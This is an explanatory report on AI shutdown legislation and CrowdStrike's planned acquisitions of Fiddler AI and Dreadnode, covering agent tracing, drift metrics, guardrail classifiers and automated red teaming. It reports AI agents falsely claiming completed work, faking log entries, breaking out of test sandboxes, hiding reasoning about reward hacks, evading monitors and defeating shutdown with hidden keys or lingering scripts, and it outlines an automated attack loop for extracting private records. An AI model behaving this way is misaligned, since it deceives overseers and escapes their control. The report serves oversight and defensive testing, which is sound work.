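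The United States has more to gain from a shutdown law because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and an order to either could stop its models worldwide. But an American order would be as ineffective as a British one against a model developed and run in a country that ignored it.

### Who holds each switch and what it stops

| | CrowdStrike's switch, November 2026 | SB 1047, vetoed | EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI Kill Switch Act, proposed |
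|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The customer's administrator | The developer, and the operator of a large computing cluster | Staff who oversee the system | The company offering the model, which DHS can order to act |
| What stops | One company's access to chosen models through a gateway | A model's training and every copy the developer controls | One high-risk system | A model for all its users, or for some accounts |
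| What triggers it | An administrator's decision, usually after an alert | Conditions in the developer's safety protocol | The overseer's judgement | For a DHS order, a covered incident |
| Who is protected | Mainly the customer | The public, against mass casualties or very large losses | People whose health, safety or rights the system could harm | The public, including the model's users |
| Copies of openly released models | Blocked if their traffic passes through the gateway | Exempt if outside the developer's control | Included if they form part of a high-risk system | Within reach only if a covered company runs them |

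CrowdStrike's switch and the Kill Switch Act would help in different emergencies. If one coding agent is deleting files on a laptop, a federal order would be far too slow and would affect millions of other people. If a widely used model starts helping its users attack power stations, a company that cuts off its own access protects only itself.

Openly released models are the hardest case for legislators. A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and someone running them on a private computer is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from them. The Kill Switch Act would have DHS consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions, but no definition would let a developer stop a copy it doesn't control. A company's own controls can reach further than the law in this case. CrowdStrike's planned endpoint termination could stop an agent that uses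 such a model on a company laptop, wherever the weights came from.

### Complexity and dependence

A shutdown law has to deal with the many computers and data centres that a powerful model runs on. The provider can still cut off all its customers by refusing their keys, without finding every machine. Stopping what the provider's own staff and agents are running is harder, and took OpenAI ten days in July.

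Other industries have long built emergency shutdown into their equipment. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the research centre CSET, gives the example of systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when they detect dangerous conditions. The comparison supports requiring AI companies to plan for a shutdown before they need one. It is less useful for deciding when to shut down, because engineers know what pressure a tank can withstand, while OpenAI's staff did not recognise the danger when they saw agents misusing a package store.

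A shutdown could also cause harm. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that one could disrupt work around the world and advises organisations to plan for it. A DHS order would also halt the insurance company's programs if they used the same model. Under the bill, DHS must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems when it writes the rules, but an insurer might not count as critical infrastructure.

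A company can prepare by arranging access to a second provider. Many AI gateways can redirect requests from one model to another, so the gateway a company installs for its own kill switch could also keep its business running when somebody else shuts down a model it uses.

### Abuse and attack

Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act specifies who gives the order, but it is weaker on when the order is justified. Its definition of a lost-control incident is so broad that a Secretary hostile to a particular company could find a pretext.

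The sponsors included some protection against abuse. The Secretary must consult two other officials, report each order to Congress and defend it in court if the company sues. But the Secretary does not have to follow the officials' advice, and nobody outside the executive branch has to approve an order before it takes effect. Requiring a judge to confirm each order within a few days would make abuse harder without delaying the first response.

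A central switch could also attract attackers, since anyone who took it over could cut off every user of a model at once. Much of this danger exists without the bill, because model providers can already suspend accounts and turn off their own services. Under the bill, the company would still operate the controls, on orders from DHS, so a hacker inside DHS would have to persuade the company's staff that a false order was real.

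### Voluntary switches and developers' promises

Supporters of the bill argue that products and promises are not enough, because no law guarantees that a developer can stop its own model. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made this argument in the sponsors' press release. CrowdStrike's switch, for example, does not cover a developer's own training and testing.

But the Kill Switch Act would not cover much of that work either, because it excludes tests and models that nobody outside the company can use. California's SB 1047 would have covered the July agents better, because its shutdown duty applied to any large model under the developer's control from the start of training. But OpenAI could already stop its tests in July. The bill's requirement to write down in advance when a shutdown was necessary was the part most likely to have helped.

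Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, makes a commercial argument for the bill. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, arguing that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't. If that is true, developers have a reason to build good shutdown controls without a law, and vendors' heavy promotion of kill switches in 2026 suggests that some customers want them. Harm to people who aren't customers is a stronger justification for a law. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract that would have let it require OpenAI to control its tests.

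Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown ability. Support that high suggests the idea is popular in both parties, but it doesn't mean voters would accept the consequences of an actual shutdown.

Some developers have made their own commitments. OpenAI's new rule on pausing after severe alerts applies to internal work, which the Kill Switch Act would mostly not cover. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026 that requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), in THE Journal, reports that the code ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy.

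Microsoft's code concerns how a model behaves, whereas a kill switch works from outside the model. Good behaviour matters most where the outside control is incomplete. A model that accepts shutdown won't hide copies of its keys or start a script meant to outlast the agent, either of which could defeat a switch that only cuts off access. But training can't guarantee that a model will accept shutdown, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train anything. It planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, and it can change the code again at any time.

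## Fiddler AI and the monitoring and explanation of agents

No matter who can stop an agent, staff still have to find out what it did and what led to it. CrowdStrike agreed to buy Fiddler AI for a reported $400 million to give customers that information. Fiddler's software tests agents before deployment, records their steps and filters the text they read and write. CrowdStrike also promises to show why an agent acted, which is much harder.

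### From loan models to agents

Krishna Gade and Amit Paka founded Fiddler in 2018. Gade, the chief executive, had led engineers at Facebook who built tools to explain why a post appeared in a user's news feed. Fiddler raised $32 million in 2021 in a round led by Insight Partners. Its customers have included the US Navy, which used Fiddler to monitor models that help underwater drones find mines.

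Fiddler began with conventional machine-learning models. Such a model takes a fixed set of inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns a number, such as the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. Banks have to justify decisions based on these numbers, so they need to know how much each input contributed.

Fiddler later extended its software to language models and then to agents. Its developer guide, *Agentic Observability*, covers how agents choose tools, how they get from a prompt to a final answer, and how an error in one step spreads to later ones. Observability means recording enough of a system's activity to work out what it did and where it went wrong.

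### Shapley values

A common way to explain a conventional model is to calculate Shapley values, which were invented in game theory to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. The model's inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Each input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added.

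Suppose the insurance company's fraud model gives an average claim a 10% risk of fraud. For one particular claim, it returns 30% given only the size of the claim, 20% given only the age of the policy, and 60% given both.

- Claim size adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 30.
- Policy age adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is 20.

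The shares add up to 50 points, the difference between 10% and 60%. An employee can tell the customer that the size of the claim mattered more than the age of the policy.

An exact calculation needs a prediction for every combination of inputs. Two inputs have 4 combinations and ten have 1,024, but a coding agent's prompt can run to tens of thousands of words. Software can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but language models and agents raise other problems:

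- Leaving out an input is harder to define. Software can replace a missing income with an average one, but there is no average word, and deleting "not" from "do not delete the backups" reverses the instruction.
- An agent's output is text, which may differ the next time. Somebody has to choose a number to explain, such as the probability that the model will call the payment tool, and model providers don't always reveal such probabilities.
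- The steps depend on one another. If an agent deletes a folder because of an error message, and its own earlier command caused that message, a high score for the message only moves the question back a step.

A coarser version can still be useful. Staff could treat the programmer's instruction, a web page and an error message as three inputs, then rerun the agent in a sandbox with each of the eight combinations of inputs present or absent. Running each combination 20 times, to even out random variation, would take 160 runs. If the agent uploads the company's keys only when the web page is present, staff have strong evidence of prompt injection, even though they don't know how the model processed the page.

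### Drift

Drift detection is easier to extend to agents because it needs only counts. Drift means that a system's inputs or outputs have moved away from what was normal in a reference period.

One of Fiddler's measures is the population stability index (PSI). Banks use it to check whether current applicants still resemble the people for whom they developed a credit score, according to Fiddler's *Measuring Data Drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI)*. The software sorts the data into categories and compares each category's current share, *p*, with its share in the reference period, *q*:

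PSI = the sum over all categories of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares are identical and has no upper limit. Fiddler documents it for conventional models, but its agent product also counts how often agents use each tool, and the same formula works on those counts. Suppose the insurance company's claims agent starts to issue more payments:

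| Tool | Share before (*q*) | Share now (*p*) | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a customer's record | 70% | 50% | 0.067 |
| Send a letter | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Issue a payment | 5% | 25% | 0.322 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.389 |

The result is about 0.39, well above the level at which staff would normally investigate. Oracle's *View Data Monitor Results* and Fiddler both set the threshold for a large change at 0.2, while some practitioners use 0.25. Payments account for most of the total because their share has grown fivefold.

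The formula can't be computed if a category is empty in either period, so Fiddler adds one to every count. It also offers the Jensen–Shannon distance, which avoids the problem by comparing each set of shares with the average of the two. For the claims agent, that distance is about 0.21.

PSI doesn't show whether a change is bad. The agent may be issuing more payments because a storm has damaged many houses. A fall in payments from 25% to 5% would also give a PSI of 0.39, since swapping *p* and *q* leaves the formula unchanged.

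Small numbers can cause false alarms. If the agent makes only 20 calls a day, it normally issues one payment. On a day with 12 look-ups, 4 letters and 4 payments, the index is about 0.23, so three extra payments are enough to cross Fiddler's threshold. However, a single fraudulent payment among thousands of calls barely changes the index. Drift detection is therefore better at catching lasting changes, such as those that follow an update to the underlying model, than a single harmful act.

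### Tests before deployment

Fiddler also lets developers test an agent before it goes live. According to *Experiments*, Fiddler's guide to these tests, a developer collects test cases with inputs and expected outputs, runs the agent on them and has evaluators score the results. An evaluator is a program that checks one quality, such as whether an answer addresses the question. The developer can then change the instructions or the model, rerun the cases and compare the scores.

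Evaluators can also check the steps an agent took. The claims agent might reach the right decision but open a medical file it didn't need, which a test of the final answer alone would miss. Fiddler can try different combinations of models and settings to find the one with the lowest risk, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026).

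Fiddler suggests starting with 10 to 20 test cases. That is enough to find common faults but not to show that an agent is safe. An agent that passes all 20 could still fail in up to about 14% of similar cases, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to pass about 300 cases without a failure to bring that figure below 1%, and even then the result would apply only to cases like those tested.

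Many evaluators are language models themselves, and Fiddler advises customers to compare some of the evaluators' scores with human judgement. Customers should also check where their data goes. Fiddler promises in a guide that the evaluators run on its own models without outside calls, but the guide's sample code uses an OpenAI model. Fiddler's *Centor Models* confirms that some evaluators rely on outside models. An insurer that tests with real medical claims would need to know which evaluators do.

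### Tracing a failure to one step

While an agent runs, Fiddler records each operation, such as a call to the model or a tool, as a "span". The spans for one task form a trace, and a session can contain several traces and agents, according to Fiddler's glossary entry *Agentic Observability*.

One of Fiddler's examples is a travel-booking system. A supervisor agent reads the customer's request and passes parts of it to agents for flights, hotels and cars. Suppose a customer asks for a trip from New York to Paris and gets the right flight but a hotel in Paris, Texas. An investigator could work backwards:

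1. The hotel company's span shows that it correctly booked what the hotel agent requested.
2. The hotel agent's span shows that it searched in Texas because the supervisor had named the United States as the country.
3. The supervisor's span shows that the customer had asked for Paris, France.

The fault lies in the supervisor's step, although no program reported an error. Fiddler's software can display the spans as a hierarchy of agents and tasks or as a timeline. It records the settings, full prompt and reply for each model call, and the inputs and result for each tool call.

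Such records also show when an agent falsely claims to have completed work. Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*, lists false claims of completed work among the problems CrowdStrike wants to address with the purchases. If a coding agent reports that all tests passed but a complete trace contains no test command, staff can see that the report is false.

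Traces usually appear on Fiddler's dashboard one to two minutes after the agent acts. An agent that takes 12 actions a minute would take 12 to 24 more in that time, so tracing is more useful for investigating damage than for preventing it.

A developer also has to connect the agent to Fiddler first, which takes little work for agents built with popular toolkits such as LangGraph and more for custom ones. CrowdStrike's sensor can record the commands of an agent that nobody has connected, if the agent runs on a computer with the sensor installed. Combining the two records is probably the best technical reason for the purchase, partly because the sensor's record could expose faked log entries like those in July.

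### The Centor models

Fiddler's filters run on Centor, a family of small language models trained to score text rather than write it. The safety model gives each text 11 scores between 0 and 1, for categories such as violent, hateful, illegal or "jailbreaking", which means trying to talk a model out of its safety rules. A score of 0.5 or more counts as unsafe by default. Customers can lower the threshold to catch more harmful text, but this also causes more false alarms.

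A second model compares an answer with the documents the agent was given. In one of Fiddler's examples, an answer scores 0.194, below the threshold of 0.5, which suggests that the agent made something up. A third model looks for personal details, such as addresses and card numbers. For passwords and keys, Fiddler uses a conventional program that recognises about 42 formats.

Fiddler advertises that the filters add less than 80 milliseconds of delay, while its *Guardrails FAQ* says less than 100. Either delay is short compared with the time a large model usually takes to reply, but it grows if the customer's application is far from the server running the filters. If a check fails at a gateway, the gateway blocks the request by default, but customers whose own programs call the filter directly have to decide what happens.

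Fiddler's accuracy claims are inconsistent. In its guide to tests, it describes the Centor models as 50% more accurate than generic models but doesn't name the benchmarks. On its Centor page, it claims only comparable quality at 10 to 100 times the speed.

The filters also support only English, a serious gap for many of the European companies CrowdStrike was addressing in Barcelona.

The safety model is limited more basically because it classifies wording, whereas an agent does harm through its actions. An instruction to pay $5,000 to a certain account contains nothing violent or hateful, so it would probably pass even if the account belonged to a thief. CrowdStrike already sells filters for prompts and outputs, so Centor adds less to its products than Fiddler's testing and tracing do.

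### Whether it can show why an agent acted

When it announced the purchase, CrowdStrike (2026) promised that companies would "understand why [an agent] acted, and prove it stayed within its task". Alspach reported that George Kurtz told the Barcelona audience the product would explain what an agent did "and more importantly, why".

A trace can often show which instruction, document or earlier step led to an action. In the travel example, the wrong country in the supervisor's message explains the hotel in Texas, and a developer can fix the fault. But the trace doesn't explain why the model wrote the wrong country when the customer had named the right one, because Fiddler records the model's inputs and outputs, not the calculations in between.

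Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace can include that text if the model provider supplies it. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually drove the answer. Fiddler uses "faithful" differently, to describe an answer that sticks to its source documents.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' stated reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer on average, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily reliable.

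The researchers also trained a model in six environments where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time in five of the six environments.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found much lower rates of unfaithfulness without planted hints. They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in this way at a rate of 13%, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The test can miss unfaithful reasoning that doesn't produce contradictory answers.

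Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better or worse. They also used short questions, which a model can often answer without writing anything down. Agents usually work on longer tasks, where a model may need its written reasoning to keep track. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that reasoning is harder to disguise when the model needs it to do the task. The models they tested could learn to hide their intentions from a monitor, but only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions from people.

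The written reasoning from the July break-in gave investigators evidence of the agents' motives that the commands alone could not have provided, but METR and OpenAI still weighed those motives differently.

CrowdStrike therefore overstates what Falcon Observe can do when it promises to reveal "the reasoning and decisions behind every agent action". The product can show what came before an action and, where available, what the model wrote about it. Staff should treat that written explanation as a hypothesis to test, for instance by removing the suspected cause and rerunning the agent.

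### Falcon Observe and the state of the deal

CrowdStrike plans to sell Fiddler's technology as Falcon Observe, a part of the Falcon platform that will combine tests before deployment, continuous monitoring and explanations. It should also produce records for audits. Kurtz called Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent" and said that "the model did it" is not an answer to give a regulator or a board.

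An aircraft's recorders store instrument readings and the voices in the cockpit, but investigators have to compare these recordings with other evidence to work out why the pilots acted as they did. Comparing Fiddler's traces to flight recordings is therefore apt, but it doesn't support the claim that the traces show why an agent acted.

Regulations also determine what an airliner must record, whereas Fiddler's customers decide what to capture and can choose to record only a sample of activity to reduce the load on their systems. A company that keeps one trace in ten will probably have nothing to show a regulator who asks about a particular payment. Keeping every trace creates a privacy problem, because the claims agent's traces would contain customers' medical details. Removing those details protects customers but could remove evidence an auditor needs.

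A trace, like Guardian's Agent Graph, can't prove that an agent "stayed within its task" unless the company has recorded what the task allowed. Before relying on Falcon Observe for audits, a company would have to define those limits, keep earlier versions and prevent the agent from altering the limits or the traces.

CrowdStrike will pay for Fiddler mostly in cash and partly in shares that recipients will get over time if they meet certain conditions, Otto reported. CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase, subject to the usual approvals, and release Falcon Observe in the quarter that ends on 31 January 2027. That leaves little time to combine the two companies' software, so the first version of Falcon Observe will probably be close to Fiddler's existing product. In early December, CrowdStrike still called the purchase a planned acquisition.

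## Dreadnode and automated attacks on AI systems

Fiddler's tests show how an agent handles the cases its developer thought of. Dreadnode, which CrowdStrike is buying for a reported $95 million, makes software that attacks AI systems to find cases their developers missed. Security specialists call this red teaming, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

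### The founders and their company

Will Pearce and Nick Landers founded Dreadnode in 2023, according to OODA Loop's company profile *Dreadnode*. Pearce had led the AI red team at NVIDIA, and Landers had been vice-president of research at the security firm NetSPI.

Pearce and Landers's best-known early work was a 2019 attack on Proofpoint's email filter, which used a model to score how suspicious each message looked. They worked out how the model scored messages, which let them send phishing emails to Proofpoint's customers. In an interview in *Dreadnode*, published by Decibel, one of the company's investors, they admit that the research lacked academic rigour, "but it worked". Falcon Guardian's prompt filters could be open to similar attacks, because they also rely on models to judge text.

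Dreadnode raised $14 million from Decibel, In-Q-Tel (which invests for American intelligence agencies) and three other firms. According to SecurityWeek's *Offensive AI Startup Dreadnode Secures $14M to Stress-Test AI Systems*, the money was for two products: Strikes, which is used to train AI agents to hack, and Spyglass, which attacks AI systems already in use. Dreadnode also runs Crucible, a website where people practise hacking AI models. Crucible has hosted a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, and Decibel reports that thousands of people have used the site.

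Brad Palm, a former Marine Corps officer, was Dreadnode's chief executive when CrowdStrike announced the purchase, Otto reported. The Org's *Brad Palm* lists his earlier post, chief operating officer.

### How an automated attack runs

A human red teamer writes an attack, reads the reply and decides what to try next. Dreadnode automates this cycle. Suppose the insurance company wants to know, before it launches its claims agent, whether a customer could trick the agent into revealing someone else's medical details. An automated test might go like this:

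1. The tester sets up a copy of the claims agent with invented customer records and describes the goal in plain English.
2. Dreadnode's own AI agent chooses the attack strategies. The examples in Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming*, the company's guide, run this agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.
3. An attacking model writes several messages and sends them to the claims agent.
4. Scoring software rates the replies. A flat refusal scores low, a reply that confirms the other customer has made a claim scores higher, and a reply with the medical details counts as a success.
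5. The attacking model drops the messages that got nowhere and writes variations of those that nearly worked.
6. The run ends when an attack succeeds or the attempts run out. The software keeps every message and reply so that developers can reproduce the fault.

The target can also be a bare model or an MCP server. Testers have to check an agent's tool calls as well as its replies. They might check whether an MCP server returns records without verifying who is asking. Agents need to be tested in a well-sealed sandbox, because a successful attack on a payment tool would otherwise send real money. OpenAI's July tests showed that sandboxes can be hard to seal.

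Scoring errors can make a result misleading. Software can reliably check whether an invented record number appears in a reply, but deciding whether advice is dangerous takes judgement, which testers often leave to another model. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used three judge models, which voted on every apparent success.

Dreadnode lets staff change the severity that the scoring software assigned to a finding, and the totals then update automatically. This lets staff correct mistakes, but it also lets a team in a hurry to launch make its own results look better. Anyone who relies on the final report should ask which findings the team reclassified and why.

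### Types of attack

Dreadnode's attacks fall into several broad categories:

- Jailbreaks and prompt injection work through the text that a model reads.
- Attacks on tools and data try to make an agent take a harmful action or give away passwords and customer records.
- Attacks on groups of agents exploit the trust that one agent places in another's messages or in a shared memory.
- Attacks on conventional models include altering an input so that the model misclassifies it, and copying a model by sending it many questions.

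NIST (2025) also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. Some of Dreadnode's strategies require the model's weights, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't use those strategies.

CrowdStrike advertises "more than 50 attack techniques" against models, agents and MCP servers, but George Kurtz told the Barcelona audience that there were more than 100. The count in Dreadnode's guide matches Kurtz's figure, but it includes attacks on conventional models and attacks that require access to a model's weights. The lower figure may leave these out, or it may be older. For Dreadnode's whole catalogue, "more than 100" is the better figure.

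Dreadnode also lists more than 600 "transforms", which alter the form of an attack, for instance by translating or encoding it. Combining 100 strategies with 600 transforms gives 60,000 possibilities, but many would test nearly the same weakness, so neither count is a good measure of quality. In the study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which covered 7,826 harmful requests, the models blocked almost all attacks that relied on a fixed disguise. Most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. For current models, a few good adaptive strategies are therefore probably more useful than hundreds of transforms.

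### Severity and the frameworks

After a test, the software ranks its findings so that developers can fix the worst first. A leak of medical records would presumably rank above a reply in an odd tone, which Dreadnode also tests for under "uncanny-valley risks".

The software then labels each finding with categories from public security frameworks. Three of them work quite differently:

- OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, publishes lists of the ten main risks for language-model applications and for agents. The list for agents includes rogue agents.
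- MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems.
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework describes how an organisation should govern, map, measure and manage risk.

An OWASP or ATLAS label can help a developer find advice on a fault. A NIST label is less informative, because almost any test result could count as measuring risk.

According to Dreadnode's *Compliance*, each type of attack has preset labels, and a progress bar shows what share of a framework's categories the tests covered. A full bar means the tests covered every category, even if the agent failed them all. The percentages also need checking, since one example gives coverage of OWASP's language-model list as 17%, or one category out of six, although the list has ten. Dreadnode suggests using these records as evidence for regulators, but regulators would learn more from the attacks and the agent's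 replies.

### AIRTBench

Automated testing depends on how well the attacking model can hack. Dreadnode's researchers measured this with *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 70 challenges from Crucible. They tested 12 models, which had to attack an AI system and retrieve a flag in each challenge. The models received the same description and starter code as Crucible's human users and couldn't see inside the system they were attacking. They wrote and ran Python code, with up to 100 steps per run, and most models had ten runs at each challenge.

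| Model | Challenges solved at least once, out of 70 | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 34.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 34 | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29 | 26.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0% |

GPT-4.5 succeeded in a larger share of its runs than Gemini 2.5 Pro but solved fewer challenges. One likely reason is that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 during the experiment, so the model had only about five runs at each challenge.

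Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 62% of its runs on the main group of prompt injection challenges, but in only 26% on system exploitation (breaking into the software around a model) and 14% on challenges rated hard. The six models with the highest success rates failed every challenge that involved fooling an audio model.

The gap between open and closed models was smaller than Dawson and colleagues suggest in their paper. They conclude that leading models are far ahead of open-source ones, and name Llama 4 as the best "truly open-source" model. But DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download, solved more challenges than GPT-4o.

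Their comparison with people is even less reliable. They report that models solved hard challenges more than 5,000 times faster. On one challenge, successful humans took 1,296 hours on average and Claude took 8.9 minutes. But 1,296 hours is 54 days without a break, so the human figure almost certainly includes sleep, work and weeks when people had put the puzzle aside. Claude's time also leaves out its failed runs, which were nine out of ten on that challenge. The models were fast, but the experiment can't show how much faster they were than people.

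The models could also use the internet, and nearly all the challenges were public. Some might have found or remembered a published solution.

These scores are for models from early 2025. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists GPT-5.5 at 96.3% on OpenAI's set of professional hacking challenges, with 12 tries allowed at each. That set isn't comparable with AIRTBench, but this score and the July break-in show that models have become much better at hacking. An automated tester running a current model should find weaknesses that Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed. Attackers can use the same models, so an agent that passed a test in 2025 needs to be tested again.

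### What a clean result is worth

Dreadnode's *Assessments* defines the attack success rate as the share of individual attempts that achieved the goal. A low rate can be misleading because the attack may still have achieved every goal. If a tester sets ten goals and the software reaches each one on the hundredth attempt, the success rate is 1%.

If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

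| Attempts | Chance of a breach if *p* = 1% | Chance of a breach if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

A tester therefore has to make many more attempts than the attacker would. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 tries has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would need to make about 5,800 attempts without a success. Automation makes that many attempts practical, which is the best argument for products like Dreadnode's.

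Real attempts aren't independent, however. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded in coding tasks 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been above 99%. Some attacks probably work quickly while others fail however often the attacker repeats them. A company should therefore ask for the results of each goal separately, because an average can hide a goal that attackers reach on the second try.

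A result also applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. Outside testers' success rate against GPT-5 fell from 89% to below 1% within two weeks of patching, according to VentureBeat. If the insurance company switches its claims agent to a new model, adds a tool or rewords its instructions, it might reopen a weakness it had closed. Developers can set Dreadnode's software to repeat its attacks whenever they change the program. But if they have trained the model to refuse the exact messages that worked before, they need to test new variations of those messages to find out whether they have removed the weakness.

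Red teaming mainly tests whether an attacker can make an AI system misbehave, so it could miss faults like those behind the July break-in and the deleted production database. Neither incident began with a hijacked agent. To find such faults before launch, a company also has to give its agents ordinary work in a realistic sandbox and see what they do when they get stuck.

### Falcon Guardian and Agentic Adversary Emulation

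CrowdStrike plans to build Dreadnode's technology into Falcon Guardian, which will use the test findings to recommend security improvements, Deutscher reported. For example, if the claims agent gave away medical details in a test, Guardian might recommend restricting the agent's access to medical files. This would be more useful than a separate report because Guardian can also show which agents of that kind are already running.

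Kurtz said that what Dreadnode's software learns will also strengthen SafeMind, CrowdStrike's family of security models. Customers should ask whether this includes findings from their own tests, since these would describe weaknesses they may not have fixed.

CrowdStrike already sells AI red teaming by its own staff, a service it launched at an earlier European conference (CrowdStrike, 2024). Dreadnode would let customers run such tests far more often, but people would still be more likely to notice a weakness that no scoring program checks for.

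On 4 November, the day after it announced the purchase, CrowdStrike launched another automated attacker, called Agentic Adversary Emulation. This product uses AI to attack a company's wider computer systems, whereas Dreadnode tests AI systems. SafeMind's Red Tempest model looks for several weaknesses that it can combine to reach something valuable. At the insurance company, it might use an unpatched server to obtain a password that opens the claims database. CrowdStrike then proposes patches, changes to settings or new detection rules, and Red Tempest repeats the attack to check that the fixes work, Alspach reported.

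AJ Shipley, the product chief, said that only the speed and scale of the attacks are new, not the techniques. The product is in early access through partners in Project QuiltWorks, a CrowdStrike programme that brings together AI labs, consultancies and other security companies. One partner, Armadin, contributes its own AI attacker, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

The two kinds of test overlap where an AI agent has access to important systems. An attacker who hijacked a claims agent could use it to try to reach the claims database, and a test of the agent alone might not show how far the attacker could get.

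### The deal and Dreadnode's open tools

CrowdStrike will pay for Dreadnode mostly in cash and partly in shares, on the same terms as for Fiddler. It expects to complete the purchase and release the testing product in the quarter ending 31 January 2027. The deal had not closed by early December, when CrowdStrike still described the acquisition as planned.

Dreadnode's team will join CrowdStrike's Cyber Superintelligence Lab, where SafeMind originated. This may make it harder for customers to get independent advice. Dreadnode's staff would be well qualified to check the 99% detection rate that CrowdStrike advertises for Guardian, but their results won't be independent once they work for CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike will also earn money from both finding weaknesses and selling the controls that address them.

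Dreadnode has published AIRTBench's code and data, and researchers who have copies can keep using them after the sale. But the challenges run on Crucible, which is proprietary, and Crucible's servers check the flags. If CrowdStrike closed Crucible or restricted access to it, outsiders could no longer run the benchmark on new models.

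## The reported $495 million, the share price and the run of AI-security purchases

*The Wall Street Journal* reported a combined price of $495 million for the two start-ups, about $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. CrowdStrike has not confirmed the $495 million figure.

### What CrowdStrike has disclosed

*CrowdStrike Is Spending $495 Million to Police AI Agents* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company has disclosed only two terms: it will pay in a mix of cash and shares, and it expects to close by the end of January 2027. CrowdStrike also used cash and shares in January 2026 to buy SGNL, whose technology supports its identity service, and Seraphic, which makes the secure browser.

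Recipients often get such shares only if they keep working for the buyer. This gives the founders and engineers a reason to stay, but it also makes the headline price ambiguous. Accountants usually treat shares with this condition as pay rather than part of the purchase price, so one reporter might include them in the price and another might leave them out.

CrowdStrike published its latest quarterly results on 23 November. The secwatch.observer summary of the filing gives the terms of the Zscaler purchase but no price for Fiddler or Dreadnode. CrowdStrike's accounts may include a price for them after the two purchases close. American rules require companies to disclose what they paid for significant purchases but let them combine smaller ones, so CrowdStrike might publish a single figure for both.

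The $495 million total is better supported than the split between the two companies. Ehsan notes that The Tech Buzz, citing unnamed sources, reported roughly $300 million for Fiddler and $200 million for Dreadnode. Those figures add up to nearly the same total, but Dreadnode's price is more than double the $95 million reported by the *Journal*. Most other coverage, including the articles by Alspach and Deutscher, repeats the *Journal*, so it isn't additional evidence for the $95 million. The split could affect the approvals CrowdStrike needs. In 2026 American companies generally have to notify the competition authorities of purchases above about $134 million, which would include Dreadnode at $200 million but not at $95 million.

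### How large the sum is

Set against CrowdStrike's own finances, $495 million is a modest amount:

| Measure | Amount | $495 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, quarter to 31 October | $1.58 billion | 31%, or about 29 days of revenue |
| Free cash flow, same quarter | $474.4 million | 104% |
| Cash on 31 October | $5.37 billion | 9.2% |
| Annual recurring revenue | $6.26 billion | 7.9% |
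| Market value on 3 November | $250.54 billion | 0.2% |
| Price of Zscaler | $43.9 billion | 1.1% |

Free cash flow is the cash from customers left after running costs and investment. CrowdStrike generates nearly enough of it in a single fiscal quarter to cover both purchases, so it does not need to borrow.

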